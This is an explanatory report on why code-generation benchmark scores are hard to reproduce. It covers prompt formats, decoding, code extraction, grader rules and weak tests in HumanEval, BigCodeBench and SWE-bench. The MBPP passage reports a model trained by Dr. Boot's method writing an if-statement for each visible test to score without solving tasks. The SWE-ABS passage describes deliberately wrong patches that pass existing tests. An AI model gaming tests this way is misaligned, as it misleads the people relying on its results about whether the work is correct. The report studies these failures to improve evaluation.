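# Reproducibility of code-generation benchmark scores

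## How a coding benchmark produces a score

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests. A program called an evaluation harness sends each task to a language model, collects the model's code, runs the tests and computes a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. Developers quote these scores to rank models. The score depends on the model, but also on the wording of the prompt, the maximum answer length, the hardware and software that run the model, and the grading rules. Reports often omit these settings, so when a model's reported scores on the same benchmark differ, readers cannot tell why.

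Three papers report different scores for DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B, a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions that each contain a bug for the model to repair. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li et al., 2023) reports 9.1%, *CursorCore* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2024) reports 29.3%, and *NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal et al., 2024) reports 48.9%, or roughly 15, 48 and 80 repairs out of 164. *Investigating Reproducibility Challenges in LLM Bugfixing on the HumanEvalFix Benchmark* (Szalontai, Márton et al., 2025) compares the three figures.

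### From task text to verdict

HumanEvalFix is based on HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to public problem sets are easy to find. Each problem has a function signature, a docstring (the description in words at the top of a function), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. Klu's *humaneval benchmark*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists HumanEval as saturated as of October 2026, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. Its procedure is still the simplest to follow from end to end, and each step has at least one setting that can change the score without producing an error message.

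The first HumanEval problem is to write a function, `has_close_elements`, that returns True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A correct solution compares every pair and takes the absolute value of the difference. The HumanEvalFix version leaves out the absolute value. Without it, 1.0 minus 2.0 gives −1.0, which is below any positive threshold, so the function returns True for every list of two or more numbers.

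The unstated setting here is the variant of the benchmark. In HumanEvalFix, which Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *OctoPack*, the model sees a faulty function and its unit tests. They also made an easier variant, HumanEvalFixDocs, which shows the docstring instead of the tests, so a model can ignore the faulty code and write the function from its description. GPT-4 scored 47.0% on the default version and 88.4% on the easier one. Singhal and colleagues state that they used the docstring variant and call it "HumanEvalFix" for short. Their other scores, including 90.2% for GPT-4 and 40.9% for StarCoder, an open code model, fit this, since they are close to the 88.4% and 41.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured with docstrings and far from the 47.0% and 8.7% they measured with tests. The 48.9% for DeepSeekCoder is therefore very probably a score on the easier task.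 The gap between 9.1% and 29.3% needs another explanation, since both teams describe the test-based version.

Next, the harness turns the task into a prompt, in a form that depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so Chen and colleagues gave theirs a header, the function signature and the docstring, and let it continue with the body. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and answers. It works best with its chat template, the role markers and special tokens that surrounded every message in that training. Developers often publish both kinds under nearly the same name, so it is easy to load the wrong one without noticing. This can change the score greatly. On HumanEvalFix, Jiang and colleagues measured 1.2% for the base version of DeepSeekCoder 1.3B and 29.3% for the instruct version. A missing template is just as easy to overlook.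 The harness that Szalontai and colleagues used, from the open research project BigCode, by default sends the instruction without any model's recommended markers.

Before the model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. Because code is full of indentation, Chen and colleagues added special tokens for stretches of whitespace, which let them represent code with about 30% fewer tokens. Whitespace can also cause problems at this step. If a harness strips the line break from the end of a prompt, the model starts from a different final token. Szalontai and colleagues found a user on the BigCode harness's issue page who failed to reproduce a published score after running HumanEval instead of its "unstripped" variant.

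Generation has the most settings. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, the software divides the model's raw scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature spreads the draw across more tokens and a low one concentrates it on the most probable, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature 0". Many harnesses also apply top-p sampling, which with p = 0.95 draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. For one 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best when a single attempt was scored and 0.8 when at least one of a hundred attempts had to succeed,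 since extra attempts help only if they differ.

The model generates text until it produces an end marker, a stop sequence or as many tokens as the output limit allows. Some harnesses count the prompt towards that limit. The context window also limits the combined length of the prompt and output. If the model reaches the output limit, the harness normally tests the unfinished program as if it were complete. Stop sequences can also cut off code that the program needs. Chen and colleagues cut the text at any new line that began with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. This suits a base model that keeps generating text after the function ends, but it would also remove a helper function written below the answer.

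An inference engine, such as vLLM, is the software that runs the trained model. It groups requests into batches for the GPU and computes in a number format such as BF16, FP16 or FP32. The format's numerical precision determines the size of the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then continues from that different token.

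The harness must then find the program in the model's output. OpenAI's repository for the benchmark, *human eval*, requires only the completion, meaning the part that follows the prompt. EvalScope, a more recent harness, extracts the code from a markdown code block. If a reply that opens with "Here is the function" is pasted directly under the signature, Python reports a syntax error and the harness records a failed task, which lowers the model's score even if the function is correct.

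Finally, the harness joins the extracted code to the tests and runs it, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty or malicious code away from the host machine. The attempt passes only if every test passes. The harness also needs a time limit because some programs never finish. EvalScope allows 4 seconds per problem by default, so a correct but slow program can fail on a busy machine.

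### From verdicts to pass@k

With greedy decoding and one attempt per task, the score is simply the share of tasks passed. With sampling, the same model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and evaluators report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k answers per task and check whether any passes, but the result varies a lot from one try to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of answers for each task, count the c that pass, and compute

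pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one.

If a task has n = 20 answers and c = 5 of them pass, the fraction of single answers (k = 1) that fail is 15/20, so pass@1 is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, the share of correct answers. For k = 5, there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible groups of answers, and C(15, 5) = 3,003 of them contain only failures. That fraction is 0.194, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.194 = 0.806.

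Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k by putting the measured pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k is biased. Here that shortcut gives 1 − 0.75^5 = 0.763, which is more than four points too low. Their own estimator is unbiased because any group of k independent answers is a fair trial of k attempts, and the formula averages over every such group. The gap between the two methods narrows as n grows, and it is easy to overlook. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the unbiased formula with 200 answers, 50 of them correct, and gives pass@10 as about 0.94, which matches the shortcut's 0.944 rather than the formula's correct result of 0.948.

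Most coding results are pass@1, the estimated probability that a single attempt at a task passes all its tests, averaged over tasks. The number of answers generated per task (n) varies between results with this same label. Chen and colleagues used 200 and Muennighoff and colleagues used 20, while a greedy run uses one. *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that n varied even within the paper that introduced StarCoder, which used 200 for open models and 20 for models behind an API. More answers give a steadier estimate, though the effect can be small. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared n = 20 with n = 1 for GPT-4, the scores differed by 0.2 percentage points.

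### The uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks

A benchmark of 164 tasks is a small sample of the programming that people might ask for. If a model's score is p and the benchmark has N tasks, the usual standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

A score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/164) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. Each task contributes 0.61 points, so a two-point lead is a difference of three or four tasks, well under one standard error.

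This figure estimates how much the score would change with a different set of tasks, assuming the tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. It does not measure the effect of different settings or the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, which only repeated runs can show. The three scores for DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B all come from the same 164 faulty functions, so the choice of tasks explains none of the 40-point spread.

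### When the model works as an agent

HumanEval and HumanEvalFix are single-answer benchmarks, in which the model replies once to each prompt and that reply is graded. An agent benchmark gives the model tools and an environment and lets it work over many steps, reading files, running commands and responding to the results. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives the agent a reported problem from a popular Python project. The agent's solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. Terminal-Bench includes tasks such as building a Linux kernel from source.

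Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. The outcome is the final state of the environment, as distinct from what the agent reports about its work. For a coding agent, the harness typically tests the files the agent leaves behind, which largely removes the need to extract code from a chat reply.

The agent scaffold is the software that supplies the model with tools, instructions and a working loop, so a score measures the scaffold and the model together. (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness.) The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment with limits on memory, processor use and time. If the system kills the container for using too much memory, the trial fails because of an infrastructure error, which can look the same as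 a wrong solution in the final percentage. Mistakes can also build up over a long trial because each step starts from the results of earlier ones.

### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

People use "reproducible" for three different aims. One is for a team to repeat its own result, to check that a change in the score comes from a change in the model. To do this, the team needs to save its settings and keep its machines and software the same.

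Reproducing someone else's result is harder because it depends on what the other team wrote down. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, later work found 81%, and Muennighoff and colleagues measured 86.6%. They suggested that the difference might come from improvements to the model behind OpenAI's API, HumanEval problems in the training data, or slightly different prompting and evaluation. They left the question open, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle it without the earlier prompts, outputs and model version.

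Giving two models identical settings does not guarantee a fair comparison. Using the same prompt for every model penalises those trained on a different format. Tailoring the prompt to each model avoids this, but then part of the difference between two scores may come from how well each prompt was written. Muennighoff and colleagues used the prompt that each model's creators recommended, where there was one. Cassano and colleagues, on their own code-editing benchmark, ran all models through one pipeline with prompts that matched each model's training but were otherwise as similar as possible. Either approach is defensible for estimating a model's best performance, provided the prompts are public.

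A repeatable setup can still be unfair. Szalontai and colleagues ran DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B on HumanEvalFix with greedy decoding. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model solved 35 tasks (21.34%). With the BigCode harness's default limit of 512 tokens, which includes the prompt, it solved 27 (16.46%), a drop of 4.88 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms. A team that kept the default limit and used the same machine and software could expect to get 16.46% on every run and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

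The score is a poor basis for comparing models, though, because the prompt and the answer share the 512-token limit. DeepSeek's recommended template opens with a preamble of about forty words on what the assistant may discuss, while the template for Meta's CodeLlama adds little more than a pair of markers. DeepSeek's model therefore has less room for its answer, and a model that writes longer replies runs out sooner. Szalontai and colleagues chose a limit of 2,048 tokens because the prompts typically fit within 1,024, which leaves every model enough space to finish the function.

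## Prompt formats and code extraction, 2021 to 2024

Long preambles such as DeepSeek's came into use with instruction-tuned models. The code models of 2021 could only continue text, so a prompt was the beginning of an unfinished Python file.

### Completion prompts and solved examples

HumanEval's prompts are zero-shot, meaning that they contain no solved examples of other tasks. One of the easier problems asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Without the two sample calls in its docstring, the prompt is:

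```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
```

The model only has to add an indented line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, a version of GPT they had trained further on code. The 12-billion-parameter Codex passed this problem in a single attempt with probability 0.9, compared with 0.005 for a harder problem that asks for the inverse of a string-scrambling function printed in the prompt. Its pass@1 over all 164 problems was 28.8%.

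The original method also included choosing a temperature for each k, and Chen and colleagues extended this to the models they compared with Codex. For GPT-Neo, an open model, they tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and reported the best result. For GPT-J, another open model, they tried only 0.2 and 0.8. Reporting the best of several runs tends to raise a score a little even if the temperature makes no difference, because scores vary by chance between runs. A team that repeats the test at one temperature will therefore probably get a slightly lower score.

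MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), another benchmark from 2021, started a different convention. Each of its 974 beginner-level tasks has a short description, a reference solution and three tests. The few-shot prompt begins with a few solved tasks, which show the model the expected layout, and ends with the new one. The description often omits the function's name, which the tests rely on, so evaluators usually show the model at least one test.

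A model that sees the tests can write code that handles only those inputs. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that learn partly from their own programs, reports this problem. When the prompt included all three tests, the model began to write an `if` statement for each one. It scored well but was no longer solving the tasks, so the researchers showed it only the first test, after two solved examples. The creators of MBPP had seen such programs only occasionally. The training method in *Dr. Boot* probably made them more common because it rewarded any program that passed.

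*Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) rewrote the MBPP tasks in HumanEval's form, with the description as a docstring under a function signature and no solved examples or tests in the prompt. The function name in the signature came from the tests. One task is to sum the numbers in part of a list, and the signature specifies that the function takes a list and two integers. The description alone does not give the number or order of the arguments. Scores from all of these prompts appear under the name MBPP, although the models were given different information.

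### Spaces, stop sequences and special tokens

Prompts can also differ in ways that are invisible on the screen, such as a space at the end. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, and in ordinary text the space is normally part of the token for the word that follows. If a prompt ends with a space, the tokenizer usually has to make that space a separate token, and the model must continue from a sequence that was rare in its training data.

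The stripped and unstripped versions of HumanEval differ in a similar way. After an unstripped prompt, the model starts by writing the indentation, whereas after a stripped one it must also write the line break, often in the same token as the indentation. If the model gives one solution a much higher probability than any other, it will probably write the same function either way.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used general-purpose harness, and has corrected several errors of this kind. *HumanEval*, the harness's readme file for that benchmark, lists three corrections in 2025 to the version for instruction-tuned models. In March the developers fixed a typo in the text that starts the model's answer. In June they corrected the prompt format and a bug in the code that locates the program in the reply. In August they removed a trailing space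 from the pass@1 version and updated the outdated prompt in the pass@64 version. The two measures had therefore used different prompts for a time. According to EleutherAI's *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, this work brought the HumanEval scores of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into line with the official ones.

Even a sensible list of stop sequences can fail if the software applies it wrongly. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes*, a bug in version 0.4.0 sometimes cut answers off too early. Scores from that version may be too low, and readers can't tell this from the final percentages.

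Special tokens can also be missing from a prompt. Many models were trained on texts that all began with a beginning-of-sequence token, and some perform badly without it. When EleutherAI added support for Google's Gemma models in version 0.4.2, it included a switch for this token. A May 2024 proposal in EleutherAI's *Pull requests* would force the token for Gemma models run with vLLM, so the first change had not covered every way of running them. The token can also appear twice if the chat template contains it and the tokenizer adds another by default. Some inference engines insert tokens of their own.

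### What instruction tuning changed

With instruction-tuned models, evaluators had to choose between several ways of asking for the same function. The table shows three for `incr_list`.

| Form of prompt | What the model receives | What it typically writes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare completion | The signature and docstring | The indented body of the function |
| Generic instruction | "Write a Python function `incr_list(l)` that adds 1 to every number in a list." | Code, an explanation or both, in no fixed layout |
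| The model's own template (DeepSeekCoder) | The preamble, a heading for the instruction, the same sentence, and a heading for the response | A short introduction, then the whole function in a markdown code block |

A harness written for completion prompts can fail badly on the reply in the last row. One of HumanEval's stop sequences is a line break followed by `def`. A base model normally produces this sequence only after it has finished the function, but in a chat reply it appears where the function begins. Generation stops there, and the harness tests the reply's introduction without any code.

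The template is also only one part of a chat prompt. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* gives separate settings for the layout of the question, the special tokens around it, and the system instruction, which is a general instruction that comes before the user's request. Another setting places text at the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. If that text opens a code block and repeats the function signature, a chat model has to continue the code almost as a base model would. This avoids most extraction problems, but according to the *HumanEval* readme, it may not work with every API. The same model can therefore receive different prompts on a researcher's own machine and through a commercial service.

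Prefilling can also affect how well a model solves the task, because a model whose answer has to begin with code cannot reason in words first. The leaderboard notes of BigCodeBench, a later benchmark, mark the models that ran without prefilling because they may have reasoned before answering.

Clean measurements of how these choices affect scores are hard to find. In a discussion titled *Can't reproduce the results on Humaneval*, a user reports that the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of CodeLlama scored 22% with a completion prompt and 25% with an infilling prompt, in which the model fills a gap in existing code. The published score was 35%. The user's infilling prompt placed `return result` after the gap, which forced every function to end that way. This may have lowered the score, but the result comes from one person's script and nobody isolated the cause. In a more careful test,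 Szalontai and colleagues found that a generic prompt lowered instruction-tuned models' bug-repair scores by an average of 6.71% in relative terms.

### Finding the program in the reply

Suppose a harness asks for a function that returns the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model writes a sentence of introduction followed by this program:

```python
import math

def greatest_common_divisor(x, y):
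    return math.gcd(x, y)
```

A model's response might contain an introduction, then `import math`, then a correct function. A simple extraction rule might discard everything before the first line that starts with `def`, which removes the introduction as intended but also removes the import. When the tests call the function, Python stops with an error because `math` is undefined, and the harness records a failure. Bench's *Code Evaluation*, the documentation for an evaluation tool, uses a very similar function to warn that an answer without its import will count as incorrect, as will a `return` statement with no function around it.

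Extracting the contents of the markdown code block works when a reply has only one. Some replies have several, perhaps one with the function and another showing how to call it, and a rule that takes only the last block would select the wrong one. Other replies have no block. Any fixed rule favours models whose replies happen to match it, so part of the difference between two models' scores can come from their formatting habits.

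Extraction errors also affected base models. In August 2022, *Correct HumanEval scores* (Muennighoff, 2022) revised the published results for BLOOM, a large open model from the BigScience research project. The earlier evaluation had left the model's end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, in the generated code. The token is not valid Python, so a correct function followed by it would fail with a syntax error.

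The largest measured effects come from tests outside coding. Version 0.4.2 of EleutherAI's harness changed how it found answers in several of these. With new parsing rules and revised prompts, the score of Microsoft's Orca 2 model rose from 0% to 42% on a set of reasoning tasks. A similar change to how a mathematics test was parsed raised an English-language score from 0% to 50%. A rule that rejects one correct program in thirty would be much harder to notice than one that produces a score of zero, which prompts people to look for a fault.

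### Three harnesses and their defaults

The BigCode Evaluation Harness leaves most decisions about prompt format and code extraction to the user. According to documentation from Cerebras, a chip company whose training software includes the harness, one option adds a prefix to every prompt. Some models need one, such as InCoder, an early code model that requires a marker identifying a Python file. Other options set the tokens around an instruction and control how answers are cleaned before the tests run. An experienced user can therefore reproduce almost any prompt, but knowing that a score came from the BigCode harness reveals little about the prompt the model received.

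The version of the harness also matters. NVIDIA's *bigcode-evaluation-harness* documents a packaged edition, labelled 26.03, with separate HumanEval tasks for completion and instruction prompts and separate MBPP tasks for completion and chat. Its default temperature is 0.1, while the original harness uses 0.2. The packaged edition generates 20 answers per task for HumanEval, 10 for MBPP and 5 for the extended versions of both benchmarks.

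Users of this edition must also send each task to the right kind of endpoint, the server address that receives requests. A completions endpoint passes the text to the model unchanged, while a chat endpoint adds the chat template. NVIDIA's *BigCode Evaluations* requires a completions endpoint for standard HumanEval and a chat endpoint for the instruction version, but accepts either for MBPP. Its sample configuration uses a completions endpoint for an instruction-tuned Llama model. This is valid for standard HumanEval, but the model then receives prompts without the template it was trained on.

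EvalPlus, a harness that also supplies larger test sets for HumanEval and MBPP, chooses the prompt format automatically. When it runs a model through vLLM or Hugging Face's software, it uses a chat prompt if the model's tokenizer comes with a chat template and a base prompt otherwise. But some developers ship a chat template with a base model, and the user then has to add `--force-base-prompt` to avoid testing it as a chat model. With other backends, such as commercial APIs, EvalPlus only offers chat mode.

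EvalPlus cleans answers with a separate tool, `evalplus.sanitize`, which removes prose and unfinished extra code. Other people can therefore check the extraction, provided the team keeps the original replies as well as the cleaned files. EvalPlus accepts either a complete program, labelled "solution", or only the body of a function, labelled "completion". If a file contains both, EvalPlus tests the solution.

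*BigCodeBench* (Zhuo, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,140 tasks that require calls to many different software libraries. Its harness also chooses the prompt by checking for a chat template, and it offers the option `--direct_completion` for base models that have a template and would otherwise be treated as instruction-tuned. According to the leaderboard notes, some instruction-tuned models have no chat template in their tokenizer files, so automatic detection would treat them as base models.

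The benchmark has two versions. In Complete, the model continues code from a long, structured docstring. In Instruct, it receives a shorter request in ordinary language. Both versions use the same tests, but the docstring includes examples that the request leaves out, so the prompts differ in content as well as wording.

BigCodeBench also reports calibrated scores. Its tasks often open with imports and constants, such as a range of ages that the function must use. A model may write a correct function but omit these lines, and the program then fails for the same reason as the greatest-common-divisor example. Calibration adds the task's opening code before the model's answer so that the missing names exist when the tests run. If the answer defines the function itself, that definition comes later in the file and replaces the earlier one. This correction is reasonable for measuring whether the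 model can write the function, but less suitable for measuring whether the reply would run as delivered, since a user who copied it would still hit the error.

Other harnesses run the benchmark with different defaults. EvalScope uses Instruct and turns calibration on. Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench*, an implementation from the UK government's AI Security Institute, always uses the Complete prompt because it includes extra examples, and adds an instruction to implement the whole function and include the imports. Each tool reports a BigCodeBench score, and someone who accepts the defaults may not know that the benchmark has more than one version.

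The official results for BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of 148 difficult tasks, suggest how much this choice matters. Klu lists the leading models as of April 2025 and notes that the project has published no newer results.

| Model | Complete | Instruct | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 29.7% | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.2% | 32.4% | 6.8 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 38.5% | 32.4% | 6.1 |
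| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 37.8% | 32.4% | 5.4 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 37.8% | 33.1% | 4.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 ranks first of the five on Complete and last on Instruct. These rankings deserve little weight, because only four tasks separate first from last on Complete and five on Instruct. The drop from Complete to Instruct is more convincing, since it appears in every row and is 16 tasks for DeepSeek-R1. The leaderboard's general rule is greedy decoding, but the entries for Claude, o1 and o3-mini are listed with a temperature of 1.

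### Controlled studies of prompt wording

Comparing two versions of a benchmark changes several things at once. A factorial experiment separates them by testing every combination of a set of changes. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, did this for five common additions to a prompt:

- two examples of an input and its correct output;
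- a request to think step by step;
- a persona, in this case a software developer who follows good coding practice;
- the function's signature;
- a list of the packages available to the function.

Each addition was either present or absent, which gives 2^5 = 32 prompts per task. The tasks were 221 Python functions from real projects, taken from the CoderEval benchmark. The team first removed from the task descriptions anything that already amounted to one of the five additions, such as an example. They then ran all 7,072 prompts three times at a temperature of 0.2 on GPT-4o, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model.

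GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1%, with only the request to think step by step, to 57.5%, with the signature and the input-output examples. The difference of 10.4 percentage points corresponds to about 23 of the 221 tasks. Khojah and colleagues call this surprisingly small, and it may be for a programmer deciding how to phrase a request, but it is large for comparing models. Averaged over all 32 prompts, GPT-4o scored 52.2% and Mistral's model 46.9%, a gap about half as large at 5.3 points. GPT-4o's score with its worst prompt was about the same as Mistral's average.

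The 10.4-point gap overstates the effect of a typical change, because it is the difference between the best and worst of 32 results, and some of that spread is chance. The team's regression analysis is a better guide because it uses all the prompts to estimate the effect of each addition. The signature improved the results of all three models. The examples helped GPT-4o and Llama 3 but had no statistically significant effect on Mistral's model. The persona, the package list and the request to think step by step had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Combining additions helped little more, and GPT-4o did better with the signature and examples alone than with all five.

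The signature probably helps because it gives the number and order of the arguments. Without it, the models often got these wrong, and the function crashed when the tests called it. Wrong function names cannot explain these failures, because the team replaced each generated name with the expected one before testing. With the signature in the prompt, a larger share of the remaining failures were functions that ran but returned a wrong answer. The persona and the request to think step by step added no information about the task and made little difference.

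This fits an earlier experiment, summarised by Khojah and colleagues, in which Fagadau and colleagues varied prompt features such as active voice and the mention of edge cases. Most of these features had little effect on the generated code. Rephrasing a request therefore seems to matter less than adding or removing information about the function. HumanEval prompts always include the function's signature, but only some MBPP prompts do, so this should cause less variation in HumanEval scores than in MBPP scores.

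There is no good evidence that models have become less sensitive to the prompt. Khojah and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These passed fewer tests, but the five additions affected them in broadly the same way. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the reasoning models of early 2025 still lost between 4.7 and 10.8 points when they received the shorter prompt. Neither source covers the models of late 2026, and HumanEval cannot settle the question because it is saturated. A more capable model may well be better at guessing what a vague request leaves out, but a faulty extraction rule can still reject a correct program it writes.

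## Tests, grading rules and access to solutions, 2021 to 2026

Once a harness has extracted the program from a model's reply, its grader runs the tests and marks the program as correct or incorrect. Benchmark creators usually publish an official grader with the tasks. Two teams that receive identical code from a model can still report different scores if they grade it by different rules.

### What an official grader fixes

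An official grader determines which tests to run, how long a program may take, which versions of Python and its libraries are installed, how the code is sandboxed, and how to count crashes and missing answers. The grader in OpenAI's *human eval* repository marks each answer as "passed", "timed out" or "failed", and only answers marked "passed" add to the score. A crash therefore counts the same as a wrong answer, even if the test machine caused it. According to the repository's readme, correct programs may fail when the machine runs out of memory, in which case the user should free some memory and repeat the test.

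Missing answers are easy to overlook, but they can change a score. Suppose a model's server fails to respond on 14 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and the model passes 120 of the other 150. Its score is 73.2% if the missing answers count as failures and 80% if the harness leaves those tasks out. In the version of the grader that Hugging Face distributes, an empty answer fails the tests, but a task with no answer is excluded from the average. The score therefore depends on whether the harness stored the failed request as an empty answer or stored nothing.

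The sandbox also affects which libraries a program can use. By default, EvalScope runs HumanEval answers directly on the user's machine, so an answer that imports an extra package can pass on a computer that has it and crash on one that doesn't. In *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 code benchmarks from the previous decade and found that only 3.6% described the environment used in their experiments, so published descriptions rarely help explain such differences.

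### Time limits and busy machines

HumanEval's time limit applies to the whole program, including all the tests for that task. The default in Hugging Face's version is 3 seconds, with four workers testing programs in parallel. A correct program that takes 2.5 seconds on an idle machine passes, but it fails if competition with the other workers for the processor slows it by a third, to 3.3 seconds. The score therefore depends partly on the speed and load of the test machine.

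Few HumanEval answers come close to the time limit. In the sample run in OpenAI's readme, the grader tests 32,800 programs in about 16 minutes. With four workers, that averages roughly 0.12 seconds per program.

Time matters more in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems where a correct but inefficient algorithm is supposed to fail. EvalScope's default limit for this benchmark is 6 seconds per test case, and a program must meet it on every one. According to the benchmark's readme, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *LiveCodeBench*, time limits can shift pass@1 by up to about 0.5 points, or around four problems in the version with 880. Users who see larger shifts can run fewer test processes at once or raise the limit. Running fewer processes is safer because it only reduces competition for the processor, while a higher limit may also let through slow algorithms that the original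 limit would have rejected.

EvalPlus bases each task's time limit on how long the reference solution, a known correct program, takes to run. According to EvalPlus' *Program Execution*, the grader allows the model's program four times as long, with a minimum of one second. When both programs run on the same machine, this corrects for a slow processor but not for one that becomes busy after the measurement. The documentation advises against running 64 test processes on a machine with four processor cores.

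### More tests for the same tasks

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus because HumanEval's tests accepted many wrong programs. One HumanEval task is to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements but then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. Small integers in a set often happen to come out in ascending order, so the function passed every HumanEval test. It failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1, because Python returns that set as 8, 1, 6.

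To find errors that HumanEval's tests miss, Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT each reference solution and asked it for difficult inputs. A program then made many variations of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The team wrote conditions to filter out invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the function expects a positive one. The grader runs the model's function and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares the outputs. By their count, the average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 in HumanEval to 764.1 in the extended version, HumanEval+.

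Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k from the extra tests was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. The tests also changed the models' ranking. WizardCoder and Phind, two open models based on CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. All of these models are now obsolete, but the extended tests are still used for base models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a HumanEval+ score of 87.3% for the base version of Beam.

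Ranking HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores together unfairly favors models tested on HumanEval, which has the same tasks but fewer tests. MBPP and MBPP+ also differ in their tasks, and MBPP+ has less than half as many. It had 399 tasks until April 2024, when EvalPlus removed 21 broken ones and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points. If no model could pass the broken tasks, a model that passed 280 tasks would go from 70.2% (280 of 399) to 74.1% (280 of 378) without any change in its answers.

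The extended tests also needed repairs, and EvalPlus corrected its data for HumanEval task 32 in three successive releases. LiveCodeBench grew from 400 problems in its first release to 880 in its fifth, and its default test set leaves out many of the original test cases to save time. A score from either project is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

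SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and their fixes. The agent receives the report and the old code but not the tests. The agent's changes must pass both the tests that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

Test results can depend on the environment. OpenAI notes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that some of the original tests failed spuriously under a different operating system or Python version. Graders therefore run each task in a container image with fixed versions of Python and the project's libraries. Scale AI, which created the later SWE-Bench Pro, similarly argues that without a consistent setup, it is hard to tell a wrong solution from a badly configured environment.

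SWE-bench's official grader runs only the test files that the human developers modified when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports what researchers found when they ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three tools. To exclude unreliable tests, they first took each test that showed a difference and ran it 20 times on the developers' own fix. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the official grader were wrong, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

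The grader also needs a parser, a program that reads the test log and identifies which tests passed. *UTBoost* (2025) combined new tests with a corrected parser and found 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had passed by mistake. The correction changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the correction, both agents had 53.6%.

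A more aggressive test-writing method had a much larger effect. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously successful patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, while the runner-up lost only 12 points and moved into first.

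One of their examples is a task to change how Django, a Python web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this conversion but passed because the original test used a text password. The new test uses other types, such as an integer, and rejects these patches. But Yu and colleagues' summary of the task does not mention non-text passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the new test too strict. The team looked for tests tied too closely to the developers' solution and loosened them, using language models to judge which alternative patches were equivalent, but some of the 2,184 rejections may still be wrong. The 62.2% is probably also too low as an estimate of correct solutions because the researchers regraded only patches that had passed, so they could not restore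 any that the official tests had wrongly rejected.

### Defective tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

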